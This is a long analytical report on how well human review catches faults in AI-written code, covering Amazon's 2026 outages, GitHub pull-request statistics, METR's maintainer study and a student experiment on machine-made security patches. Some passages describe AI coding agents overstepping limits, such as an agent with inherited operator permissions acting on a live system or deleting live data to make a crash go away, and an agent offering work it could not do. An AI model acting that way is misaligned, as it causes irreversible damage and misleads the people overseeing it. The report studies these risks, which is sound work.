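The outage on 5 March was the worst, with about 50 times as many lost orders as the one on 2 March. Amazon counted only one incident involving AI, and the internal documents link Q to the 2 March outage. If both are right, a rule about AI-assisted changes would not have covered the 5 March outage. The change behind that outage also bypassed Amazon's existing approval process, so requiring a more senior approver would have made no difference. A deployment system that blocks any change without a recorded approval would have forced someone to look at it, but Amazon has not published the change, so outsiders can't judge whether a reviewer would have noticed the problem.

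Staged deployment would have limited the damage even if the reviewers had noticed nothing. With this method, a company releases a change to a small share of customers first and extends it to more only if errors and orders stay normal. If the 5 March failure had reached only 1% of customers for the same length of time, Amazon would have lost roughly 63,000 orders instead of 6.3 million. Engineers can stop a bad release this way without understanding why it fails, which is useful when nobody can explain the code. But the method works best for failures that quickly affect errors or orders. The faulty ratings patch could pass every stage because it produces a wrong average without crashing anything.

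A senior reviewer might have helped with the incident on 2 March, which was probably the one involving the outdated wiki, although Amazon did not say so. A senior engineer who knew that the page was out of date could have stopped the change, especially if the patch documentation had given the source of the advice, but one who trusted the page would have approved it. The rule would also have depended on the engineer making the change recognising that a change based on AI advice was "AI-assisted". Kernel contributors were unsure about much the same question when deciding whether to add the Assisted-by tag.

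### Approving a patch and authorising an action

As far as the reports show, the December outage involved no patch to approve. A reviewer can spend an hour on a patch because it doesn't change the live system until someone deploys it. They can test it on a copy of the system first, and the team can usually reverse it later. When an agent acts directly on a live system, the effect is immediate, may be permanent, and depends on the state of the system at that moment.

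An agent can bypass review without intending to. If the developer in the earlier web shop example gave the agent access to the live database along with the bug report, the agent could stop the crashes by deleting every unrated product. No code would change, every test would still pass, and a senior engineer would have no pull request to review.

The surest protection against a destructive command is to deny the agent permission to run it. If the agent's role lets it read the product table but not delete from it, a delete command fails even if nobody is watching. At AWS, the agent instead inherited all of its operator's permissions. A person may need broad permissions for rare emergencies, but an agent working on one bug usually doesn't.

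The company can also make the agent ask before it acts, as Kiro does by default, but the operator may then answer dozens of requests a day. Hembree (2026), in *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails*, reports that Amazon's top security engineer considers this kind of oversight broken because people are inconsistent. A second person's approval is more useful if the company requires it only for rare, destructive actions, such as deleting a live environment, because the request will then stand out.

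Amazon's own remedy, peer review for production access, comes earlier. Taken literally, it means a colleague decides whether someone may access the live system, before anyone knows what an agent will do there. That review could have exposed the overly broad role in December. But once the colleague approves access, the agent can do anything the role allows, so protection still depends on how limited the role's permissions are.

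### Too few senior reviewers

Even where senior approval is the right response to a failure, a company may not have enough senior engineers to provide it. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that code review used to keep up because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Agents now write code faster than a senior engineer can read it. NDTV reports that AI allowed Amazon's engineers to ship more code, which caused problems in the company's review process.

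Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that patches per developer at Meta rose by 51% over about a year, and the amount of code in each patch that a person submitted rose by 106%. Over the same period, the share of patches reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

Take an invented team of eight junior or mid-level engineers and two senior ones. The eight submit 80 AI-assisted patches a week, and a senior engineer needs half an hour to review each. That comes to 40 hours, or half of the two seniors' combined working week. If the team's output then grows as Meta's did, and longer patches take proportionally longer to read, the weekly load becomes

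$$80 \times 1.51 \times 0.5 \times 2.06 \approx 124 \text{ hours}.$$

The two seniors have only 80 hours between them, even if they do nothing else. They would have to let patches queue or read them less carefully.

PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* criticises the company for wanting more oversight with fewer people. Amazon (2026) had announced about 16,000 job cuts in January, but these covered corporate roles in general, so the total does not show how many experienced reviewers left. Several engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day, but Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the rise in outages.

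The usual reply is that senior engineers need to approve only the risky changes. Wharton recommends senior review for AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, legal compliance or customers' experience. AWS's *Change Management categories and priorities* advises its customers to approve recurring low-risk changes automatically. Anthropic's Claude Code team bases human approval on risk, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026). If one in ten of the invented team's patches needs senior approval, and those patches are of average length, the load falls from 124 hours to about 12.

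This makes the workload manageable, but someone has to sort the changes correctly without reviewing each one in full. Size is a poor guide, since the faulty ratings patch added only two lines. The importance of the system is a better guide, but it would not have been enough in December. Cost Explorer was not part of the retail store, and Amazon described the interruption as extremely limited, so a list of critical retail systems would have left it out. A company would also have to sort changes by what they can do, and require approval for any that delete live data, widen permissions or reach all customers at once.

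### The missing before-and-after data

No figures on defects before and after Amazon's new rules appear to be public, although the 90-day reset would have ended in early June 2026 if it began with the March meeting. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* likens the reset to a large-scale experiment.

A simple count of outages would be hard to interpret. Amazon reportedly chose the systems because they had suffered several incidents that affected orders. Some will have had an unusually bad run, and their record would tend to improve without any new rule. Extra approvals also slow teams down, and a team that deploys half as many changes may have half as many outages even if each change is as likely to fail as before. A fair test would compare failures per deployed change with those on similar systems outside the reset. Counting completed reviews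 would not replace that comparison. Terkowitz (2026) published an October memo in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The memo told the company's engineers that counts of code changes and reviews are "deeply flawed" measures because they are disconnected from what matters.

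## How AI pull requests are reviewed on GitHub

Amazon keeps its approval records private, but anyone can see the pull requests of a public project on GitHub, including the comments, the date of the merge and the account that merged the code. Several research groups have used AIDev, a collection of pull requests by coding agents. The part they use most contains 33,596 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, all in repositories (stores of a project's code and its history) that more than 100 GitHub users had bookmarked. OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of them, and Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code wrote the rest.

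### Who comments on agents' patches

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted who left review comments on each of these pull requests.

| Who commented | Pull requests | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| Only AI agents | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| Only people | 1,316 | 3.9% |
| People and AI agents | 4,034 | 12.0% |

There was recorded human activity on 5,350 pull requests, or 15.9%. Both people and agents commented on 4,034 of the 12,975 reviewed pull requests, or 31.09%, according to the paper's table. The 40.34% given in the paper's text is a misprint.

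Duma and colleagues treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed, because they can't tell a maintainer who read the patch and approved it without commenting from one who never opened it. The 15.9% is therefore not the share of patches that a person read. Some comments also involve no review. Of the 11,118 comments by people, 28% were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a formatting error, and 7% were commands to other automated tools. The remaining 65% include both detailed criticism and comments like "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), and the researchers could not reliably separate the two.

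A pull request that received no comments or review can also have been rejected. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers had closed most of the pull requests they marked as slop without any comment or review. They may have been tired of explaining, had a policy of not replying, or discussed the patch privately.

Much of the low figure comes from the choice of repositories. In the repositories where Duma and colleagues could compare agents' pull requests with people's, people commented on 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. Their counts imply that people commented on only about 10% of the 23,980 agent pull requests in the other repositories. Those projects seem to leave little written record of review, and the figures don't show whether they treat human patches any differently.

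In the shared repositories, about 26% of people's comments on agents' patches were instructions to an agent, compared with 2% of their comments on human patches. Among reviewed pull requests in these repositories, 25% of those from humans had comments only from people, compared with 8% of those from agents.

These data end in July 2025, when coding agents were new to most projects, and habits may have changed since. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* analyzes a different collection, drawn from each repository's full history. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human pull requests, which stayed at about 14%. However, the paper also cites research by Yu and colleagues, which found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they got used to agents.

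The answer also depends on who counts as a reviewer. In the same analysis, 40.1% of the agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had called up the agent, and the corresponding figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' patches get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author seems safer when a patch is plausible but wrong. The developer who asked for the ratings fix in the earlier web shop example already believes that the problem is a crash on products without ratings, and has no particular reason to think about products with one.

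### Merged without a written remark

Duma and colleagues did not report how many of the unreviewed pull requests projects went on to merge, but a lower limit follows from another paper. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) counts 24,014 merges among the same 33,596 pull requests. Even if projects had merged every one of the 12,975 pull requests with comments, the remaining merges must have come from those without:

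$$24{,}014 - 12{,}975 = 11{,}039.$$

Projects therefore merged at least 54% of the pull requests without comments, and at least 46% of all merged pull requests had no written comments from a person or an AI reviewer. The true numbers are higher, because projects also rejected some pull requests that had comments. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that projects closed 21.6% of all the agents' pull requests without merging them, and that 6.9% were still open.

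Agents rarely merged these patches by themselves. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found 54 merges, or 0.24% of the total, in which the recorded approver was an agent or another bot. In 33 of them, a person had already finished a review and the bot only carried out the merge. The other 21 had no recorded review, though a person may have set up the project to merge automatically once the tests passed. So nearly every merge has a human account that can be held responsible for it.

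The person who submits an agent pull request often merges it too. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that submitters merged 77.5% of the merged agent pull requests themselves, compared with 57.6% of the human ones. Someone else may still have reviewed them, since many projects let submitters merge their own work once a colleague has approved it. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people had made with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

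In the same paper, merged AI-assisted pull requests from people with no ownership of the codebase averaged 0.18 comments and 0.15 reviews, while those from the main owners averaged 0.68 and 0.62. For pull requests made without AI, outsiders received slightly more attention than the owners, with about three comments and five and a half reviews each. Maintainers normally review strangers' patches more closely, so the AI figures probably reflect who these outsiders were and which projects they worked on more than any special trust in AI.

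Reviewers describe themselves as strict about AI patches. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents rated how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed the automatic checks. For all eight types of change in the survey, they were less willing when an AI had written it. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI's change lower than a person's and 21 rated it higher. Even for added tests, the split was 81 to 39. The researchers found no evidence that experienced reviewers differed from beginners in this.

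The survey and the merge records need not conflict. Respondents probably imagine a patch from someone else, whereas in many GitHub merges the developer requested the patch from an agent and has at least seen it. Still, at least 11,039 merges had no comments, which is hard to reconcile with reviewers usually demanding an explanation, unless they got it elsewhere.

### What longer review conversations mean

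When people do comment on an agent's patch, the conversation tends to be slightly longer than one about human-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations, each about one block of changed lines, from 300 GitHub projects between 2022 and November 2025. Conversations that a person started about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, and those about an agent's code averaged 11.8% more, or just under two.

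The comment count includes the agent's own replies, so the extra 0.2 comments are not necessarily a sign of closer scrutiny. Two thirds of the conversations about agents' code continued after the reviewer's first turn, usually with the agent responding. In one 16-turn exchange in a project called Agoric SDK, a reviewer asked the agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, then wrote that it could not create pull requests, and the reviewer complained that it should have told them before offering. The exchange uncovered no defects, whereas a reviewer would expose the fault in the ratings patch by asking one question about products with a single rating.

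Reviewers' remarks led to a related change straight after the first human turn in 47.6% of cases for human-written code, but only 17.5% for agents' code. This gap is less worrying than it seems, because conversations that ended at that point led to a change about half the time in both groups. Nearly all the conversations about human code ended there, while only a third of those about agents' code did.

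The content of the comments may matter more than their number. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to sort each conversation's first comment by type. Questions meant to understand the code, such as why a line was there, made up 31% of reviewers' comments on human-written code but 17% on agents' code. Reviewers of agents' code were also more likely to suggest a change without asking a question or naming a weakness (33% against 12%). They seem to treat the agent more as a tool to instruct than as a colleague with reasons for its choices. That is understandable, since a model's account of its reasons may not match how it produced the code, but a reviewer who stops asking questions also won't ask about the single rating.

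The comparison has limits. The data include only 6,519 conversations that a person started about an agent's code, compared with 116,874 about human-written code. Zhong and colleagues identified agents by their accounts, so a patch that a developer generated with AI and posted under their own name counts as human-written. Agents and people may also work on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

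### Fixes that follow a merge

Review comments are weak evidence of whether review works. What happens to the code afterwards is a better test. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed merged patches for 30 days to see whether anyone had to fix them. It used AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and compared the agents' patches with human ones from the same collection.

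For each merged pull request, the researchers searched the same repository for a later one that was labelled as a fix in AIDev, was merged within 30 days, and changed at least one of the same files. They ignored files that change almost every time, such as changelogs. The search found a candidate for 22.9% of the agents' merged pull requests, but many candidates had changed the same file for another reason. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 50 pairs by hand, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified the rest using the descriptions, commit messages and changed lines. One researcher then checked new samples and confirmed 54 of the 60 pairs that the model had classified as direct fixes.

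After this check, 4.5% of 4,505 agent merges had a verified fix. In the period that both datasets covered, verified fixes followed 74 of 2,012 agent merges (3.68%) and 95 of 4,063 human merges (2.34%).

Some projects fix bugs faster than others, and a project with many agent patches and quick maintainers could create a difference on its own. The researchers removed this effect by making the comparison inside each repository and then combining the results. For repository $i$, let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the numbers of agent merges with and without a fix, $c_i$ and $d_i$ the same for human merges, and $n_i$ the total. The combined odds ratio is

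$$\text{OR} = \frac{\sum_i a_i d_i / n_i}{\sum_i b_i c_i / n_i}.$$

Across the 218 repositories with both agent and human patches, the ratio of agent to human fix rates was 1.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. The raw counts give almost the same ratio, about 1.59, so differences between projects explain little of the gap. The absolute difference is modest, at about 37 fixes per 1,000 agent merges against 23 per 1,000 human ones.

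This is some of the better evidence that agents' patches from that period reached the main code with more defects, but it isn't conclusive. The comparison matches patches by repository and time period, but not by size or difficulty. Agents also make fixes easier. The agent that wrote the original patch also opened 69.6% of the fixes to agents' merges, and a developer who can request a fix in one sentence may correct a small fault they would otherwise have left alone. In that case, the higher number of fixes would partly reflect more defects being noticed.

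The count also misses every defect that nobody noticed within the 30 days. The faulty wavesurfer.js fix described earlier caused no crash and could have gone unnoticed for a long time, as could the ratings patch. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues therefore treat their rates as minimums. They also cite Liu and colleagues, who found that 22.7% of the agent-introduced problems flagged by automatic code checkers were still in the latest version of the code.

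Across all agents, merged pull requests that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time under review and had fewer comments and reviews than those that didn't. But among those in the same repository that changed the same number of files, pull requests with ten times as many comments and reviews had 2.4 times the odds of a later fix, and review time made no clear difference. The likeliest reason is that difficult patches attract discussion and also contain more mistakes. The strongest sign of a later fix was the number of commits, the separate rounds of changes in a pull request. Pull requests with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds. A maintainer could treat a high number of commits as a warning that a patch needs another look, but these results don't show whether looking again would help.

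### Reverts

Projects sometimes revert (undo) a bad patch instead of repairing it. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) found that 11.5% of human merges were reverted within 90 days. The table shows each agent's revert rate next to its merge rate from *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* and its follow-up fixes from *Who Finishes the Job?*.

| Agent | Pull requests merged | Fix within 30 days | Revert within 90 days |
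|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 3.5% | 12.5% |

Codex's patches were reverted about half as often as people's, while Devin's were reverted more often than people's. The other three agents did not differ clearly from people. Codex also had the highest rate of follow-up fixes, so whose patches cause more trouble depends on whether one counts reverts or fixes. The contrast between Codex and Devin is based on thousands of merges, but the figures for Claude Code are based on few, only 63 for fixes.

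Kraishan's method for finding reverts is rougher than the one for follow-up fixes. He took the file that each patch changed most and searched the messages of later commits to that file for signs of a revert. As described, this would also count reverts of other people's changes to the same file, which are likely in busy files, and it misses cases where a developer rewrites the code without mentioning a revert. The comparison between groups is therefore more informative than the rates themselves, but it would also be skewed if some agents mostly work on busier files.

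Codex's pull requests are also the least likely to have review records. Kraishan found records for 5.4% of them, compared with 51.2% for Copilot. Yet Codex has half as many reverts as Copilot, when one would expect it to have more if review were the main thing keeping bad patches out. This doesn't mean review is useless, since developers may give Codex smaller and safer tasks, or check its work before they open a pull request, when GitHub doesn't record the check.

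Kraishan also searched the added lines for patterns that often indicate a security problem, such as a password written into the code. He found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones, though Claude Code's rate was 9.5%. Its pull requests were about eight times as long as the others', so they had more room for such patterns. A match doesn't prove that the code is vulnerable, and this kind of search can't find a logic error like the one in the ratings patch.

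### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that pass the tests

These records do not show what a careful reviewer would have found. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, paid four maintainers to review 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 real problems. The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades patches by running tests. The maintainers work on scikit-learn (a machine learning library), Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). They did not know which patches came from AI, and they had to accept each patch or request changes, as they would in their own projects.

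METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without telling them so. They accepted only 68%. If all 47 patches were correct, the false rejection rate would be about 32%, although a request for changes is milder than a final rejection. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being ready, so many of their objections were probably small.

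METR scored AI models relative to the 68%, so a model scores 50% if maintainers accept 34% of its patches. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests were not fit to merge. The tests rarely rejected valid patches. The maintainers also reviewed some patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem.

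The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not solve the problem or had bugs of their own, some broke other parts of the program, and others worked but were verbose or did not follow the project's conventions. These reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its passing patches that did not solve the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would have failed the tests with earlier models had only code quality problems, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of Anthropic's models.

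"Unfit to merge" is thus a wider category than "incorrect". Wang, Pradel and Liu's estimate that about 11% of plausible patches were incorrect came from other tools and a different method, but both results can be true, because a maintainer may refuse a patch that works. The distinction matters for sign-off because a long-winded patch slows down the next developer, while one that miscalculates an average misleads customers from the first day.

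METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, shows how these problems occur together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests written by the projects' developers. METR's own staff then read 15 of the patches and found none ready to merge. Of the four that had passed all the tests, one still had a fault in its main functionality, three had poor or missing documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a patch that had passed, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the maintainers had needed for the average task.

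Projects on GitHub merged 71% of agents' pull requests, which seems high next to these results, but the conditions were different. METR's agents had one attempt at a task that someone else had chosen, with no feedback. A developer on GitHub can pick a task that suits the agent, discard bad attempts before a reviewer sees them, and send the patch back for improvement. METR also worked with mature projects that have high standards, and it paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. Few reviewers on GitHub have that incentive. However, METR's maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks.

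The 2026 study covers models released from mid-2024 to September 2025, which are old by now, and METR thinks better instructions could have solved many of the quality problems even with those models. Newer agents may well do better with maintainers, but higher test scores alone would not be enough to show this. METR estimates that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a 50% chance of passing the tests on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but had the same chance of satisfying a maintainer only on tasks that take about 8 minutes.

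METR's figures also can't show what share of defects maintainers catch. Apart from the tests, the maintainers' verdict was the only measure of whether a patch was good, so a defect that a maintainer overlooked counted as a pass.

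## An experiment on whether reviewers recognise wrong machine-made patches

*On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci, 2024) reports an experiment in Amsterdam that asked 72 master's students in computer science to judge 34 machine-made fixes for security vulnerabilities. Every patch had passed its tests, and the students knew this, so they could identify the wrong ones only by reading them. Experts had already established the quality of each patch, so the researchers could count the defects that reviewers overlooked, which was not possible in METR's study.

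### The patches and the experts' verdicts

The patches came from seven automated program repair tools published between 2016 and 2022. Six were general-purpose, and the seventh, SeqTrans, specialised in security. The researchers ran the tools on 79 vulnerabilities from real Java projects. Only 14 of the vulnerabilities received patches that passed the tests, and the researchers chose seven of those. One was a flaw in Apache Commons Compress, a library for compressed files, that could cause an endless loop in a program.

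The verdicts follow an earlier study by Bui and colleagues, in which three experts analysed patches by hand until they agreed. There are three classes:

- A correct patch removes the vulnerability and preserves what the program otherwise does.
- A partially correct patch removes the vulnerability but may break something else.
- A wrong patch passes all the tests, including the one that demonstrates the vulnerability, but drastically changes what the program does.

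Of the 34 patches, 17 were wrong, 10 were partially correct and 7 were correct. The ratings patch from the web shop would be partially correct by analogy, though it isn't a security fix. It stops the crash but shows 0 for products with a single rating.

Bui and colleagues called the middle class "security-fixing". Papotti and colleagues renamed it because the original name would have given students a hint. The class was meant for patches that fix the vulnerability completely but have side effects, but the new name could also be read as meaning an incomplete fix. One student called a patch partially correct because it checked for some bad inputs but not for illegal characters. Disagreements between students and experts about this class are therefore hard to interpret, and the comparison between wrong and correct patches is more reliable.

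The students had 90 minutes of training on vulnerabilities and, a week later, an introduction to the software they would use. In a three-hour laboratory session, a code editor showed them each vulnerable line with four or five candidate patches. They classified every patch and chose one to adopt for each vulnerability.

### How the students classified the patches

According to a chart in the paper, the students called 43.33% of the wrong patches wrong and 10.89% of them correct, and they called 24.32% of the correct patches correct. The 43.33% figure conflicts with the totals from the paper's own table of answers, which are as follows.

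| Experts' verdict | Students said wrong | Students said partially correct | Students said correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (17 patches) | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| Partially correct (10 patches) | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Correct (7 patches) | 56% | 22% | 22% |

Some of the chart's figures differ slightly from these totals, apparently because the chart averages the rates for the separate vulnerabilities. Averaging the rates calculated from the table's counts gives exactly 10.89% and 24.32%. But it gives 64% for wrong patches called wrong, so the 43.33% is probably a mistake.

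Papotti and colleagues conclude that wrong patches are easier to identify than correct ones. That conclusion holds with either figure, because it only compares two rates. If the 43.33% were right, the students would have called fewer than half of the wrong patches wrong, but that would still be a higher rate than the 24% they managed on correct patches. They would also have labelled many of the remaining wrong patches "partially correct", which shows they had noticed some problem.

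That wrong patches looked easier to identify than correct ones is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because the students called most patches wrong. Two thirds of all their answers were "wrong" and only 12% were "correct". If they had answered at random in those proportions, they would still have identified 67% of the wrong patches and only 12% of the correct ones. Comparing how often they answered "wrong" for each kind of patch is a fairer test, and the difference was small: 67% for wrong patches and 56% for correct ones.

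"Correct" was a rarer and more informative answer. Students gave it to 22% of the correct patches, about twice the rate for wrong ones and three times the rate for partially correct ones. The researchers had expected students to confuse correct patches with partially correct ones, but the data did not support this. But most of the patches in the experiment were defective, and about three in five "correct" verdicts were for patches the experts had classed as wrong or partially correct.

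Three tools produced correct patches for the endless loop in Commons Compress by removing code that served no purpose. One student recognised this, but others rejected the patches because they "just remove parts of the code". To judge such a patch, a reviewer has to know what the deleted code was for, which the changed lines alone don't show.

In their plan for the experiment, which has the same title as the final paper, Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2022) wrote that confirming their hypothesis about wrong patches would mean that review is an "effective last line of defense" against gross mistakes. The final paper also describes the results as encouraging. Whether they are depends on how many defective patches reviewers accept and how many good ones they reject, both of which can be calculated.

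### What such a review would let through

If a company deploys only the plausible patches that a reviewer calls correct, and its reviewers perform like the students, it will deploy 10.89% of the wrong patches and 24.32% of the correct ones.

| | Half wrong at the start | One in five wrong at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches deployed | 54 of 500 | 22 of 200 |
| Correct patches deployed | 122 of 500 | 195 of 800 |
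| Share of deployed patches that are wrong | 31% | 10% |
| Share of correct patches lost | 76% | 76% |

With $p$, $d$ and $f$ as before (the share of defective patches, the share of those that reviewers reject, and the false rejection rate), the share of deployed patches that are still wrong is

$$q = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

Here $d$, the share of wrong patches rejected, is 89%, counting "partially correct" as a rejection because that verdict also stops a patch. The share of good patches rejected, $f$, is 76%. Reviewers who reject that many good patches would reject most of the wrong ones even if they could barely tell the two apart. Passing review multiplies the odds that a patch is wrong by $(1-d)/(1-f)$, or about 0.45, which cuts them by a little more than half, whatever they were before.

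The company could be less strict and deploy every patch the reviewer doesn't call wrong. By the counts in the paper's table, it would deploy 44% of the correct patches but also a third of the wrong ones. If half the patches were wrong before review, 43% of the deployed ones would still be wrong, which is only a slight improvement.

An organisation could also require two approvals, as Amazon reportedly did on its critical systems. If the two reviewers made their mistakes independently, the share of wrong patches among those deployed would fall from 31% to 17%, but only about 30 of the 500 correct patches would be approved. The real improvement would be smaller, because some wrong patches mislead many people, and a second reviewer is least likely to catch those. For a flaw in Apache Commons Imaging, 14 of 73 answers classed SeqTrans's wrong patch as correct, while no answer did so for one of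 the wrong patches in the Spring framework.

Losing good patches does more harm in security than it would in the web shop, because rejecting a security fix leaves the vulnerability open until someone writes another fix. In practice, a reviewer would often ask for changes or more evidence instead of discarding the patch, so the 76% need not be lost for good, but each request takes up someone's time.

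The second column of the table also depends on reviewers judging patches the same way when only one in five is wrong. In the experiment, half the patches were wrong and another 29% were partially correct, and seeing so many poor patches may have made the students stricter. Reviewers who rarely see a bad patch might accept a larger share of both good and bad patches.

### Choosing a patch and trusting its source

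Students did somewhat better when they had to pick one patch to adopt. Four of the seven vulnerabilities had at least one correct patch, and for those the students chose a correct one 51% of the time, while random picks would have succeeded 36% of the time. The other three had no correct patch, but the experiment still required students to choose one, whereas a real reviewer could reject them all.

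SeqTrans was the most popular source even before the students knew that it specialised in security. They adopted its patches in 185 of 511 choices, although the experts had classed six of its seven patches as wrong. SeqTrans had more chances to be chosen because it was the only tool that offered a patch for every vulnerability, but the students also adopted its patches about twice as often per patch as those of the other tools. Papotti and colleagues suspect that SeqTrans's patches looked more like typical security fixes. If so, the students were responding to a familiar pattern rather than to whether the patch worked in that program.

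In the second phase, the researchers told the students that one of the tools specialised in security and let them revise their choices. They correctly named SeqTrans to one group and falsely named a general-purpose tool to the other. Students in both groups switched towards patches from the tool named to them. The misinformed group made a larger share of the switches open to it, but the data were too uncertain to show whether the groups really differed.

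The true information did not help. In the group that received it, the researchers counted 36 switches from one wrong patch to another and 17 from a correct patch to a wrong one. SeqTrans had produced a correct patch for only one of the seven vulnerabilities, so a student who followed its reputation on any of the others would end up with a wrong patch. An accurate record of a patch's origin can therefore lead reviewers to worse decisions if they take it as evidence of quality.

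Papotti and colleagues attribute the switches to authority bias, the tendency to believe or obey whoever appears to be an expert. They considered whether the students had just used the second phase to think again, but rejected this because so many switches brought no improvement or made the choice worse. Their design can't fully settle the cause, because no group got a second look without new information. Students who heard about a specialist tool just before they could change their answers may also have taken it as a hint from their teachers.

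Trusting a specialist is also reasonable for someone who can't judge the code, provided that the specialist is usually right, but the students had no information about how often SeqTrans was right. Telling them that it had fixed one of these seven vulnerabilities correctly would have been more useful than telling them that it was a security tool. Papotti and colleagues recommend telling developers how often a tool is wrong. They also cite a survey in which only 9 of 103 developers named a tool's reputation as a possible influence on their trust in a patch. The students' switches suggest that reputation can have more influence than developers expect.

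Similar behaviour occurs outside programming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions that carried an AI label. They were less likely to correct a false suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Checking a patch takes far more effort than accepting it, so the first of these conditions is common in code review. (Whether reviewers favour or distrust code because an AI wrote it is a separate question.)

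### How far the results apply

The students were not experienced security reviewers. Of the participants, 58% had no experience of finding vulnerabilities and 77% had none of security testing, although most had used Java in university projects. Only 41% agreed that the training had been sufficient, but 86% agreed that they had had enough time.

Papotti and colleagues defend using students as participants by citing research in which students and professionals performed similarly when first using a new technique. That argument works for the repair tools, which were new to nearly everyone. It is weaker for the main task, because judging whether a patch closes a security hole depends on knowing how attackers exploit such holes, and a professional may have years of practice at that. The students also had no submitter to question about the patch.

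The order of the patches may also have mattered. The first three in each list received 72% of the adoptions, compared with about 62% if adoptions had been spread evenly. The researchers tested a model in which students take the first patch that seems correct to them, but it didn't fit the data. They concluded that students tended to favour earlier patches and that future experiments should control for this. METR checked whether maintainers grew stricter or more lenient when they saw another AI model's patch for a problem they had already reviewed, and found no sign of either.

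Because the experiment used older tools, its results may overstate or understate how well reviewers recognise wrong patches today. Coding agents write more fluent code than a tool that fixes a bug by deleting a line, so their wrong patches may be harder to spot. They can also explain their patches and write extra tests, which might help a careful reviewer. As with older tools, a security patch can pass its tests and still be harmful. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites research on more than 20,000 programming problems in which the language model Llama 3.3, working alone, introduced about nine times as many new vulnerabilities as human developers did, in patterns that functional tests were unlikely to catch.

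The 24% is also an average over only seven correct patches, and students' acceptance of each ranged from 4 to 29 of 73 answers. A different selection of patches could have changed the average a lot, so the worked figures illustrate how filtering works and shouldn't be used to forecast any company's results.

### How a bad patch affects the person fixing the bug

A reviewer who rejects a machine-made patch often has to help find a better fix after seeing the machine's attempt. In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, Tao, Kim and colleagues (2014) tested how seeing such a patch affects people. Their 95 participants were 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers from 11 companies, and 23 people, most of them developers, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks.

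The participants tried to fix up to five real bugs in two open-source Java projects. For each bug they received one of three aids: the name of the faulty method, a "good" machine-made patch, or a "poor" one. Both kinds of patch passed the tests. These labels came from an earlier survey in which 85 developers and students ranked the patches by how acceptable they found them. Three evaluators judged the 337 submitted fixes and accepted a fix only if it passed the tests and did what the original developers' fix did.

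| Aid | Correct fixes |
|---|---|
| Name of the faulty method | 52 of 109 (48%) |
| Good machine-made patch | 82 of 116 (71%) |
| Poor machine-made patch | 37 of 112 (33%) |

The benefit of good patches is well supported. Tao and colleagues found that a good patch multiplied the odds of a correct fix by 3.5, after adjusting for the bug, the type of participant and their experience. The harm from poor patches is less certain, because its p-value in the same analysis was 0.09 and a difference of this size could plausibly have arisen by chance.

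Good patches helped most on the hardest bug, where an error appeared several lines after the code that caused it. With the good patch, 70% of the submitted fixes were correct, and without it nobody succeeded. On the easiest bug, people who had only the name of the faulty method did better than those with either patch.

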